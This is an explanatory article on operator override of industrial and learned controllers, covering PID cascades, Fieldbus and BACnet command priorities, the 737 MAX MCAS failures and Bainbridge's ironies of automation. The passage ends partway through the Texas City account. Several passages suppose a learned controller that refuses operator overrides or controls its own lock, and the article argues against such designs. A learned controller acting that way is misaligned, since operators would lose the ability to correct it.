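# Human override of learned industrial controllers

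## Control loops, cascades and the operator's place in them

Human override of an industrial controller means replacing an automatic command with one from the plant's operator. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and large heating systems depend on automatic control loops. Each loop measures one quantity, such as a temperature, flow or level, and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to hold that quantity at a chosen value. Engineers call this regulatory control. An operator can take over a loop from a screen in the control room, and the operator's command stays in force until they release the loop. In nearly every plant, the controller being overridden is a short formula with two or three adjustable numbers. Some plants have begun to try learned controllers, whose rules for choosing actions come from training on data or in simulation.

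### A single loop

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the base, and the lighter components rise as vapour while the heavier ones run back down. The temperature partway up is a useful guide to how well the separation is going, so the plant holds it steady by opening or closing the steam valve.

The measured temperature is this loop's process variable. The value the plant wants, say 90 °C, is the setpoint. The error, e, is the setpoint minus the process variable, so a column at 88 °C has an error of 2 degrees. From the error the controller computes an output, u, which here is the valve position as a percentage of fully open. The usual rule is the proportional-integral law:

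u = K·e + I

dI/dt = (K/Ti)·e

The proportional term, K·e, responds to the current error. If K is 3% of valve travel per degree, an error of 2 degrees opens the valve by 6 percentage points. The integral term, I, is a running total of past error. It rises while the column is too cold, falls while it is too hot, and stays constant when the error is zero. The integral time, Ti, determines how fast the integral term changes for a given error. With a Ti of ten minutes, a constant error of 2 degrees adds another 6 points over ten minutes, the same amount the proportional term added immediately.

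The proportional term alone can leave a lasting error. Suppose the feed to the column turns colder and stays that way. The column now needs more steam permanently, but the proportional term supplies extra steam only while there is an error, so the temperature settles somewhere below 90 °C. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example in which the setpoint rises by one unit. With proportional gains of 1, 2 and 5, the process ends up short by 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of a unit. A higher gain shrinks the gap but makes the process swing more, and at a gain of 8 the example becomes unstable. The integral term removes the gap because it keeps changing, and so keeps moving the valve, as long as any error remains. The loop can therefore come to rest only where the error is zero. This holds without a detailed model of the column, provided that some resting point exists.

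*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that the first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. The proportional controllers that followed in the 1920s still needed someone to correct a constant in the formula by hand whenever conditions changed. Engineers then automated this correction, calling it "automatic reset", and it became the integral term.

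Many controllers offer a third term that responds to how fast the error is changing. A controller with all three terms is called a proportional-integral-derivative, or PID, controller, and the name is still used when the derivative term is switched off, as it seems to be in most of them. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, where 94.4% of the controllers were proportional-integral and only 3.7% used all three terms.

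All of this describes automatic mode, in which the controller computes the output. In manual mode a person sets the output, and the formula has no effect on the valve. (Control systems also have other modes, and rank them all.) While a controller is in manual, its integral term can drift far from any sensible value, a fault known as windup, unless the controller tracks the valve position the person has chosen.

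### Two loops in series

The single loop is slow to correct for changes in steam pressure. The flow through a half-open valve depends on the pressure in the steam main, which also supplies other units. If one of them starts up and the pressure drops, less steam reaches the column even though the valve has not moved. The temperature controller cannot respond until the column has cooled, and a large column cools slowly.

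The standard fix is to add a second loop. A meter measures the steam flow, and a flow controller moves the valve to hold that flow at a setpoint. The temperature controller no longer moves the valve directly. Its output is now the flow controller's setpoint, in kilograms of steam per hour. Two loops joined in this way form a cascade. The temperature loop is the primary, or outer, loop, and the flow loop is the secondary, or inner, loop.

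Skogestad takes his list of the benefits from a 1967 textbook by Shinskey. In the column, the flow loop corrects a pressure drop in the steam main before it affects the temperature. It also responds faster than the valve alone would, which speeds up the temperature loop. Five points of valve travel near the closed end may pass a very different amount of steam from five points near the open end, and the flow loop compensates for this so that the temperature controller doesn't have to. Finally, the temperature controller can set the exact flow of steam heating the column instead of just the valve travel.

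A cascade works well only if the inner loop is clearly faster than the outer loop. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the outer loop's response time should be at least 4 times the inner loop's, and preferably 10 times. At a ratio of 4, the inner loop has covered about 98% of the distance to its new setpoint before the outer loop has properly reacted. At 3 or below, the two loops begin to interact and can make each other oscillate. The drawback of the rule is that each added layer is slower than the one beneath it. A column may well have a composition controller that sets the temperature setpoint, and a downstream unit that sets the composition target. With four such layers, a ratio of 10 between neighbours and a flow loop that responds in 10 seconds, the slowest loop responds in 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

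### The layers of a plant

Slow controllers are also stacked on fast ones across the whole plant, though names for the layers vary. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), has four tiers, from field devices through regulatory control and advanced process control to production control. Skogestad leaves out the hardware and has three layers, which are regulatory control, supervisory control and optimisation. The table puts the two schemes together.

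| Layer | What it does | In the column |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Measure the process and act on it | Thermometer, steam flow meter, steam valve |
| Regulatory control | Holds single quantities at their setpoints | The temperature and steam-flow loops |
| Supervisory control | Chooses setpoints for several loops at once | Moves the 90 °C target as the feed changes |
| Optimisation | Finds the most profitable way to run | Weighs product purity against the price of steam |

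A supervisory controller is often a model predictive controller (MPC), which runs a mathematical model of the process forward in time and picks the moves with the best predicted result. It mostly writes setpoints for PID loops and seldom moves valves directly. Skogestad reports that industry usually has no automatic optimisation layer at the top, so people do the economic calculations by hand or engineers build them into the control layers below.

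The safety instrumented system is equipment separate from this stack. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. On the column, it might shut off the steam when the pressure gets too high, whether the controls are in automatic or manual.

The operator works across several layers of the control hierarchy. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* place the operator alongside the supervisory controller in one layer and the optimiser in the next layer up. This is a fair picture of the job, since an operator does by hand whatever no computer is doing at the time, and can also intervene in the regulatory layer. *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, a 2002 paper by Desborough and Miller from the control-systems maker Honeywell, reports that operators change setpoints, switch loops from automatic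 to manual, set valve outputs directly and alter the limits inside an MPC, making hundreds of such interventions per shift. A continuous plant has between 500 and 5,000 regulatory controllers, too many to run by hand for long, but an operator is running part of the plant by hand at any given moment.

Of 26,000 PID controllers in Desborough and Miller's data, 36% counted as "open loop", meaning they spent more than 30% of the recorded time in manual or with their output stuck at a limit. This figure overstates deliberate override, because a stuck output may only mean that a valve has run out of travel, and some loops, such as a bypass used only at start-up, belong in manual. Even so, Desborough and Miller reported that operators had removed automatic action from almost 30% of loops. These numbers are a quarter of a century old and describe one vendor's sample, so they should not be taken to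 represent plants today.

Desborough and Miller also sketch how a loop ends up in manual. A night-shift operator changes a controller's gain because the plant is running for maximum throughput. Nobody tells the day shift, which is trying to save energy. The loop starts setting off alarms, and the day operator puts it in manual. That calms the process but uses more energy, and the operator has to adjust the loop by hand for the rest of the shift. The override was reasonable, since the controller was behaving badly and the operator could not see why.

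### Where a learned controller can sit

Engineers often train learned controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions on a process, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after each. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that earn more reward in the long run. For the column, the reward might drop with every degree of error and every tonne of steam used. Training produces a function, typically a neural network, that takes in measurements and returns an action. The action can enter the plant at three points.

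A learned controller can replace the proportional-integral law, reading the column's temperatures and flows and setting the steam valve's position directly. Such a controller need not have a gain K, an integral time Ti or an integral term that an engineer could inspect. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller of this general kind for a polymerisation process. Its developers had to give it past measurements as well as current ones, because the process responded to each action only after a delay.

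The action can also be a setpoint. The temperature and flow loops stay unchanged, and the learned controller sets their targets, much as an MPC or an operator would. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a real installation of this kind, a research factory's heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller switches each heat producer off or to one of two temperature setpoints, and sets the store to charge, discharge or idle. It sends these commands through the programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that already ran the network. That computer still handles the pumps, valves and temperature loops, and it restores the old rule-based control if the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range.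 The network ran stably under the learned controller, but its performance fell well short of the simulated results.

A learned controller may also leave the valve and setpoint alone and instead adjust the gain K and integral time Ti of the proportional-integral law, which still computes every valve movement. Bloor and colleagues cite work in which an agent trained on a wide variety of simulated processes learned to tune controllers quickly on processes it had not been trained on.

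Some designs fall between these categories. Bloor and colleagues describe one that builds the PID formula into the neural network. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used trained agents to search for good parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark, and an ordinary PID controller tuned with those parameters then did the controlling.

Where a learned controller sits in the cascade matters more to the operator than how it was trained. An operator who overrides a controller that drives the steam valve directly has to set the valve manually, with no automatic loop in between. If the controller only writes setpoints, the operator can enter a different one and let the familiar loops carry it out.

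### How common each kind is

About 97% of the 11,600 regulatory controllers in a classic survey reported by Desborough and Miller used PID. The survey covered eighteen sites in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper. Desborough and Miller explained that PID works well almost everywhere, people understand it, and every control system comes with it already programmed, whereas anything else could take up to a hundred times the effort to install. In 2024, Hägglund and Guzmán still put PID's share of industrial control solutions above 90% in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world*.

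Hägglund and Guzmán add a reason that bears on override. Plant staff know how to switch a PID controller between manual and automatic, or retune it, without jolting the process. More advanced controllers often lack these functions or need an outside consultant to enable them. They recall that adaptive controllers in the 1970s and 1980s and fuzzy controllers in the 1990s were each supposed to replace PID, and that industry now rarely uses either. Their title makes plain that they are advocates of PID, but their point about operators is practical and applies equally to learned controllers.

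Reinforcement learning has been widely researched but is little used in plants. Bloor and colleagues sort its uses into batch processes, regulatory control, setpoint scheduling and supply chains, and note that many methods in the regulatory layer aim to augment PID rather than replace it. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides the chemical work into tuning PID controllers and learning control rules directly. *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries* (Paz Ramos and Busboom, 2025) found a trend towards hybrids with established control methods, but most implementations remained in simulation. Lademann and colleagues, whose own work is an exception, said much the same of industrial energy systems in May 2026. Other exceptions include a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in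 Japan.

Industry uses machine learning mostly for tasks other than control. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is most established in soft sensors, models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity, such as product quality, from easier measurements. In joint guidance for infrastructure operators, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, mainly give examples of spotting faults, predicting maintenance needs and advising staff. Some modern local controllers do, however, run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

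Even research aimed at deployment keeps a conventional controller as a backup. *DEPLOY-RL* (November 2026) presents a statistical test of whether a trained controller is fit to run a given process. The test can return "abstain", in which case a PID controller or an MPC runs the process instead. The paper's evidence comes from a simulated paper mill and a public benchmark from 1993.

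## What counts as an operator override

An operator override can replace either a controller's output or its setpoint, and it ends only when a person releases it. On the distillation column, an operator might put the steam-flow controller in manual and set the valve to 40%. The operator might also cut the link from the temperature controller and type in a steam flow directly, leaving the flow loop to move the valve. Both are overrides. The usual shorthand, that the override always wins, runs together four separate claims:

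1. The command takes effect at once. From the controller's next calculation onwards, the operator's value is the one that goes to the valve or the inner loop.
2. It needs no consent from the controller. Neither the control rule nor any program acting for it can block or delay the command.
3. It holds until a person releases it. It does not lapse, and no program can cancel it.
4. The automation does not undo its effect by other means.

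An engineer can check the first three conditions on a single loop by putting it in manual, entering a value, watching the valve, and then having the software try to take the loop back. The fourth concerns the whole process. For example, an operator might open the steam valve to warm the column, and another loop might respond by drawing more heat out at the top. The valve stays where the operator put it, but the column hardly warms. Testing the steam loop alone would not reveal this.

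### Other things with the same name

Process engineers already use "override" for one automatic controller displacing another, with no person involved. This arrangement is called override control or selector control. Peter Morgan, a control specialist interviewed in the trade magazine Control (2020), gives the example of hot water flowing into a header pipe. A flow controller normally positions the valve, but the piping downstream can only take water up to a certain temperature, so a temperature controller is added to enforce that limit. Both controllers send a valve position to a low selector, which passes the smaller one to the valve. While the water is cool enough, the flow controller's value is smaller and sets the valve position. When the temperature exceeds the limit, the temperature controller's value drops below the flow controller's and takes over.

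The two kinds of override can act on the same valve. Morgan recommends locking the temperature controller in automatic, so that a hurried operator has only one place to intervene. But if the operator's manual value also passes through the low selector, the operator can close the valve further but cannot open it beyond the temperature controller's output.

The automation supplier Rockwell uses "override" for something close to the opposite of an operator override. In Rockwell's *Operating Modes*, Override is a mode that only a program can request. It sends the valve to a preset value, typically a safe one, and while it is on, the loop ignores an operator's request for manual mode. Hand mode also comes from a program and takes priority over the operator's manual mode, but it usually means that someone in the plant, rather than the operator in the control room, has taken control of the valve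 at a local switch.

A device can also go into "local override" with nobody involved. Instrumentation Tools' *Foundation Fieldbus function block Modes* describes this as the device holding its last calculated output after detecting a fault.

Several protective functions are also easy to confuse with overrides. An interlock is logic that forces or forbids an action while some condition holds, such as keeping the steam shut off while the column has no cooling water. Overriding a controller does not alone remove an interlock. Rockwell Automation's *Configure PPID instructions* describes a separate checkbox for whether Override mode should also bypass interlocks, and the bypass applies only to those the engineer has made bypassable. Bypassing a safety function means switching off a protection, usually for testing or repair, without sending the process a new command in its place. Rockwell Automation's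 *T80016 User Manual* seems to use "override" in this sense. It recommends that the system return a specific acknowledgement on a separate signal so that the operator can check that the right request got through. An emergency stop halts equipment but does not let the operator choose a valve position. Safety functions of this sort generally take priority over the operator's commands, so they fall outside the definition.

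An override replaces the controller's choice of output, so a limit on that output does not count as one. If an engineer caps the steam valve at 80%, the controller still chooses the valve's position within that limit.

### How Foundation Fieldbus ranks its modes

Foundation Fieldbus, a digital standard for connecting instruments, valves and controllers, expresses the operator's precedence as numbers. Its software is divided into function blocks, such as a PID controller or a block that drives a valve. Each block is in one of eight modes, though not every block supports all eight. The numbers in the table come from Rockwell Automation's *Control Mode Priorities and Indications* (2002), and most of the descriptions come from Yokogawa's *Block Modes*.

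| Mode | Priority (8 = highest) | Control order (8 = highest) | What determines the block's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of service | 8 | 1 | Nothing: the output stays frozen |
| Initialization manual | 7 | 2 | The state of the blocks downstream, because the path to the valve is broken |
| Local override | 6 | 3 | A tracking signal, or the last value before a fault |
| Manual | 5 | 4 | The operator |
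| Automatic | 4 | 5 | The control formula, using a setpoint stored in the block |
| Cascade | 3 | 6 | The control formula, using a setpoint from another block |
| Remote cascade | 2 | 7 | The control formula, using a setpoint from a program on another device |
| Remote output | 1 | 8 | A program on another device, bypassing the formula |

The two columns of numbers rank the modes in opposite orders. The control order follows the traditional view among control engineers that cascade is a higher mode of operation than automatic, and automatic a higher one than manual. Each step up automates more of the work but adds something that has to be functioning. Automatic needs a good measurement, cascade also needs a second controller, and the remote modes need another device and a working link to it. A plant with every loop in its highest mode is running as its designers intended. The priority order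 shows which mode should prevail when a part fails or a person steps in. It puts the modes that depend on the least first, so more automated modes have less authority.

To apply the ranking, a block stores the mode someone has requested (the target) separately from the mode it is in (the actual). NI, another supplier, lists two further fields, for the modes the block permits and the mode it normally runs in. When the target and actual modes differ, the block has used the priorities to determine the actual mode. The priorities also determine whether anyone can write a new value to the block in that mode.

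The target field can hold more than one mode at a time. If an operator selects manual on a loop that was taking setpoints from a remote program, the block can keep both manual and remote cascade as targets. Manual then governs the output, while the setpoint can continue to follow the remote program's value. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* calls the entry with the lowest priority, here remote cascade, the retained target. Fieldbus uses a third ranking, the dominance order, for these double entries. It ranks the automatic modes differently, with remote output above remote cascade, cascade and automatic, but manual still ranks above all four.

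A learned controller that runs on a separate computer and writes setpoints uses remote cascade mode, which has priority 2. If it drives the valve directly, it uses remote output mode, which has priority 1, the lowest. The operator's manual mode has higher priority than both.

In Fieldbus, manual ranks above every mode in which a control formula or a remote program chooses the output, but three modes rank above manual. Out of service takes the whole block out of use. A block in initialization manual has no path to the valve, so an operator's command would not reach it. Local override is the only one of the three in which another signal takes priority over the operator's command. Yokogawa describes a block in this mode as following whatever signal an engineer has connected to its tracking input.

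### Locks, slots and who may release

Other systems rank command sources differently, and some are hard to reconcile with the conditions about consent and release. Rockwell Automation's *Process Command Source (PCMDSRC)* ranks the sources that may command a device, from highest to lowest: hand, out of service, maintenance, override, external logic, program, operator. The operator's low rank matters less than it seems to in ordinary use, because an operator can take an unlocked device from the program with a single command, and if both issue commands at the same moment, the operator's takes precedence by default. But the program can lock itself in, and the operator cannot take control while the lock is on.

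A locked program fails the condition that an override needs no consent. The lock could be defended as an engineer's decision made in advance, perhaps to stop anyone from interrupting a delicate start-up sequence. That defence is fair for fixed logic that people have read and approved, but it would not cover a learned controller with write access to the lock, because the controller's own output would then determine whether the operator could override it.

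Under the same scheme, an operator's override can end without anyone releasing the device. Rockwell gives the program a command that can take control back from an operator who has not locked the device. An operator lock prevents this. Rockwell Automation's *PPID active command source* confirms that a PID loop locked to the operator does not accept requests from the program. However, the program-driven Override bypasses an operator's lock unless an engineer changes the default setting.

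Building systems handle the release of an override more explicitly. BACnet, a common standard for heating, cooling and ventilation equipment, gives each commandable point sixteen priority slots, and the value in the lowest-numbered occupied slot takes effect. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* puts manual and automatic life-safety commands in slots 1 and 2, critical equipment control in slot 5 and the manual operator in slot 8. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) labels slot 8 "Operator override". If an operator sets a fan to 60% in slot 8, a scheduling program writing to slot 16 can't change the fan's speed while that value remains in slot 8.

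The operator's value stays in slot 8 until someone writes an empty value, NULL, there, and the next occupied slot then takes over. This almost matches "holds until released", except that the protocol doesn't require a person to do the releasing. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a client can clear a slot by writing NULL at that priority, and a BACnet client can be either software or a person at a screen. Only the access rights to slot 8 ensure that a person, rather than software, releases the override.

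Building control schemes don't all rank commands in the same order. PEMI's *Command Priority* describes a five-level scheme with the operator at the top, above smoke control and emergency commands, whereas BACnet puts life safety first.

### Commands out of range and people who disagree

When an operator in manual enters an output above the loop's limit, the result depends on the equipment. Suppose the steam valve has an upper limit of 80% and the operator enters 95%. Mitsubishi Electric's *Melsec Q Series* manual describes output limits that work only in automatic, so the valve would go to 95%. In Rockwell Automation's *Enhanced PID (PIDE)*, the limits apply in manual only if an engineer has switched on a setting that is off by default. Yokogawa notes that a Fieldbus block may limit the operator's manual output, in which case the valve would stop at 80%.

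If an operator types 95% and a fixed limit reduces it to 80%, the result still counts as an override, because the operator's choice has replaced the controller's and the controller cannot use a fixed limit to block it. It no longer counts if the controller can move the limit while the plant is running, because the controller could then shrink the operator's range to nothing. The screen also needs to show 80%, not the 95% the operator typed, or the operator will misjudge how the column will respond.

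Rockwell ranks hand control above everything else, so a technician at the valve overrides the operator at the screen. This fits the definition, which places people above controllers and lets each plant decide how to rank people. A setting at the equipment can also put an automatic controller above the operator, which is a less obvious problem. According to the *Priority assignment* section of a chiller manual, a unit whose operating type is set to Local or Remote ignores priorities sent over the network and applies the value its own controller has determined. Someone may have chosen that setting for a good reason and left it in place, but the operator's command then stays in its priority slot with no effect.

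Two operators can also disagree. BACnet's slots exist partly to settle such conflicts. OPC Foundation's *Terms used from BACnet standard* gives the case of a schedule, a facility manager and a service technician who all want to control the same object. Between two people with the same rank, the later command normally stands, since Siemens requires only that a new command have a priority equal to or higher than the current one. The second operator has in effect released the first one's override. The definition therefore requires that "a person" release the command, but not that it be the same person. Otherwise the day shift could not undo what the night shift had left in manual.

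### An override that did not hold

A well-documented failure of an override comes from aviation. The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pilots could also move with electric trim switches on the control wheel. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so the pilots were already flying manually when it acted.

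On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS. At first, the pilots' switches worked as an override should, letting them stop or reverse the trim movement at any time, without delay or software approval. But if the sensor still read high, MCAS commanded the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the sequence. In about the last six minutes of recorded automatic trimming on the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement but did not fully cancel the last few. The crashes killed all 189 people on the Lion Air flight and 157 on the Ethiopian flight.

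The first condition to fail was that an override holds until a person releases it. A pilot lets go of a trim switch when the trim is where it should be, much as a plant operator lets go of the mouse after setting a valve to 40%. Neither intends the automation to resume what it was doing, so letting go should not count as releasing the override, though one could argue that it does. The software ended the override when the command ended. According to a review by the American regulator, the FAA (2020), releasing the switch reset MCAS and so made the next activation possible.

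The pilots were also pulling back on the control column, which moves a different surface, the elevator. This override was a failure of the fourth kind, because MCAS left the elevator command unchanged but countered its effect by moving the stabiliser. Each activation moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position, so the movements added up. The FAA found that after enough activations, the crew could no longer compensate with the elevator alone.

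Two cutout switches gave the pilots an override that lasted. They disconnected the trim motor from both the automatic commands and the pilots' electric switches, so the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's flight before the crash used them. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to their destination. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. The flight data show two brief electric trim inputs shortly before that crash, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

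Boeing's redesign of MCAS deals with the two failures separately. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and the pilots' trim switches can no longer reset it. It can still push against a pilot who is pulling back, but it stops moving the stabiliser while the elevator has enough travel left for the pilot to control the aircraft's pitch. The software also now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

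## Why the operator is given the last word

Engineers rank the operator's command above the controller's even though the controller usually does the job better. A temperature loop corrects the column around the clock, and no operator with hundreds of other loops to mind could match it. The case for giving the operator precedence concerns the exceptional hours when their commands conflict. It rests on five premises about what information a controller can have, what an operator may know, who is fit to judge an override, what people need in an emergency, and who answers for the result.

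### What each side knows

A controller is reliable only while its sensors measure the plant correctly and its model or training data still resemble the plant. Suppose the column's temperature loop drives the steam valve directly and the thermometer sticks at 88 °C, 2 degrees below the setpoint. With the settings from the earlier example, the integral term then opens the valve another 6 percentage points every ten minutes, regardless of the column's actual temperature. A valve that starts half open is fully open after about 83 minutes, and the column is overheating even though the controller has applied its formula correctly.

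Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that a control loop can also "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that nobody notices the trend until it is beyond control. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs, for instance, the loop opens the steam valve a little further each day, and the temperature stays at 90 °C until the valve is fully open.

Learned controllers depend more than conventional ones on the plant behaving as it did in the past. A proportional-integral loop needs no detailed model of the plant, whereas a neural network learns its control rule entirely from the conditions in its training data or simulator. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant produces data unlike its training data, and note that a change to the production process can have the same effect. They add that safety-related edge cases are hard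 to capture in industrial data. A learned controller is therefore likely to have had the least training in the conditions that prompt an override.

Operators sometimes know things that no sensor reports. A field operator may smell a leak, or a technician may phone to say that a transmitter is off for calibration or that a crew is working next to the column. None of this enters the control formula. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, vibration and voltage readings. Learned control weakens the argument that operators sometimes know more than the controller, but only a little. A PID controller reads one measurement, while a learned controller can read dozens and may respond to a pattern across them that a person would miss, but it still has no input for what the technician reports by phone.

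### Who should judge an override

A controller allowed to refuse foolish overrides would judge them with the same thermometer and rule it uses to run the column, so a fault that makes an override necessary would also make the controller treat it as a mistake. Suppose the reading is stuck at 88 °C while the column overheats, and the operator closes the steam valve. The controller calculates that the column is too cold and that closing the valve will make it colder, so it refuses the command.

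This reasoning argues only against letting a controller judge overrides of itself. A separate device with its own sensor would not share the controller's error, which is one reason to keep the safety instrumented system separate from the ordinary controls.

With a learned controller, people would also struggle to tell a sound refusal from a faulty one. Bainbridge argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can at best judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She asked whose decision should stand if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. An operator who cannot follow a learned controller's reasoning has little reason to trust its refusal, but may also override the controller when it is right.

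A fixed rule also lets the operator know beforehand what a command will do in an emergency. If acceptance depends on the controller's assessment, an operator who shuts the steam valve has to check whether the command took effect and, if it did not, find out why and what else might work. The 737 MAX crews had to do something similar when MCAS kept undoing their trim commands. Bainbridge, citing a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse, writes that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Otherwise, she writes, the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. Operators can learn the conditions of an ordinary interlock from a logic diagram, but they could not learn a trained refusal rule that way, and retraining might change the rule.

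CISA and ASD's ACSC state the remaining premise: "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." Someone who has to answer for the column needs the power to act on it, though being responsible does not make the operator more likely to be right. Engineers also exercise human responsibility when they design a controller to refuse certain commands, if they chose the refusals and can defend them. They have not done so when a refusal emerged from training and nobody foresaw it, so the premise supports operator override more strongly for learned controllers than for fixed logic.

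### When accepting every override is the better rule

These premises make it plausible that overrides are often right, but the cost of the wrong ones matters too. Let p be the probability that an override is right, B the loss from blocking a right one, and A the loss from accepting a wrong one. Accepting every override is better than blocking every override when

p·B > (1 − p)·A

or, rearranged, when p is greater than A/(A + B). The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from any plant.

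| Case | p | B | A | Expected loss from blocking, p·B | Expected loss from accepting, (1 − p)·A | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Accept |
| A wrong override is disastrous | 0.7 | 10 | 100 | 7 | 30 | Block |
| Independent protection caps the disaster | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Accept |

If wrongly overriding the controller and wrongly deferring to it cause equal losses, the operator needs to be right only half the time. If a wrong override causes a loss of 100 and wrong deference a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 91%, which few people could reach under pressure. Operators made a disastrous override at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed. If separate protection limits the loss from a wrong override to 10, the threshold falls back to one half. Giving the operator precedence over the controller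 is therefore easiest to defend where separate protection can overrule the operator.

The probability p refers only to the occasions when the operator overrides, and it can be low even for a careful operator. Suppose a controller is at fault in 100 hours out of 10,000. The operator overrides it in 80 of those hours, and also overrides it needlessly in 1% of the other 9,900 hours, or 99 times. Only 80 of the 179 overrides are right, so p is about 0.45. If the losses are equal, blocking would now be the better choice. As the controller becomes more reliable, p falls, even if the operator's judgement is no worse.

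However, blocking a correct override may well cause a larger loss than accepting a needless one. An operator can notice the result of a needless override and release it, but if the controller blocks a correct one, the operator is left with a faulty controller and no way to stop it from the screen. If B is 20 and A is 10, the threshold drops to one third, and accepting the override is again the better choice at a p of 0.45.

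A controller that blocked selectively could beat both blanket rules if it could tell right overrides from wrong ones. With p at 0.7 and both losses at 10, as before, a controller that stops 60% of the wrong overrides saves 1.8 of the expected loss of 3. It does more harm than good if it also stops more than about 26% of the right ones. A controller with a stuck thermometer would block nearly every right override for as long as the thermometer stayed stuck.

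### Bainbridge's objection

The main objection to giving the operator precedence is that people take over badly, which would make p low and A high. Bainbridge's classic explanation is that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks usually include taking over when the automation fails.

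Manual skill fades without use. Studies that Bainbridge cites found that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become inexperienced again. If they take over, they may set the process oscillating, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections. Taking over also requires more skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

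Operators' knowledge of the plant has the same weakness, because they gain it by acting on the process and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

An operator also needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over at once acts on very little information. Operators can't keep the picture current by watching constantly, since vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. The process therefore has to be monitored with automatic alarms, but someone still has to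 notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings does not ensure that they will notice, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need an automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable one is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She wanted operators to be better prepared for slower failures, and did not propose letting the automation refuse their commands. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator.

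Critics have replied that her account undervalues what operators contribute. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), in particular, treats human variability as an asset without which few of the usual remedies for human error would work. The two positions are compatible, because the freedom that lets an operator improvise around a fault no designer foresaw also allows a bad override.

### Texas City

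On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents. The CSB's main account, *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), describes an operator's override that was badly wrong.

The crew was starting up a distillation tower 170 feet tall. Liquid entered near the middle, and the heavier part left at the bottom through a level control valve. The written procedure called for this valve to be in automatic, with the level setpoint at 50% of the transmitter's range. The day operator kept it closed by hand instead. He believed his instructions were to send no heavy product to storage, and he wanted a high level in the tower to protect the furnace, which could be damaged if the flow from the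 tower stopped. Feed resumed at 9:51 a.m. and soon reached about 20,000 barrels a day, but the heavy product did not start to leave the tower until 12:59 p.m.

The miscalibrated level transmitter covered only a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet of the tower, and its reading fell as the tower filled.

| Time | Actual level | Level shown to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 67 ft | 8.65 ft (93% of range) |
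| 11:50 a.m. | 98 ft | 8.4 ft (88%) |
| 12:42 p.m. | 140 ft | 8 ft (80%) |
| 1:04 p.m. | 158 ft | 7.9 ft (78%) |

The operator expected the level to fall as the tower heated up, so the reading looked right to him. One high-level alarm had been active since 3:09 a.m., but crews routinely filled the tower past that alarm during start-ups. A second alarm, with its own switch, should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did. He took its silence as confirmation. The glass gauge on the tower had been too dirty to read for years. The control system showed the flow in and the flow out on different screens and did not calculate the difference. The outflow meter also gave a false reading of about 4,100 barrels a day while the valve was shut.

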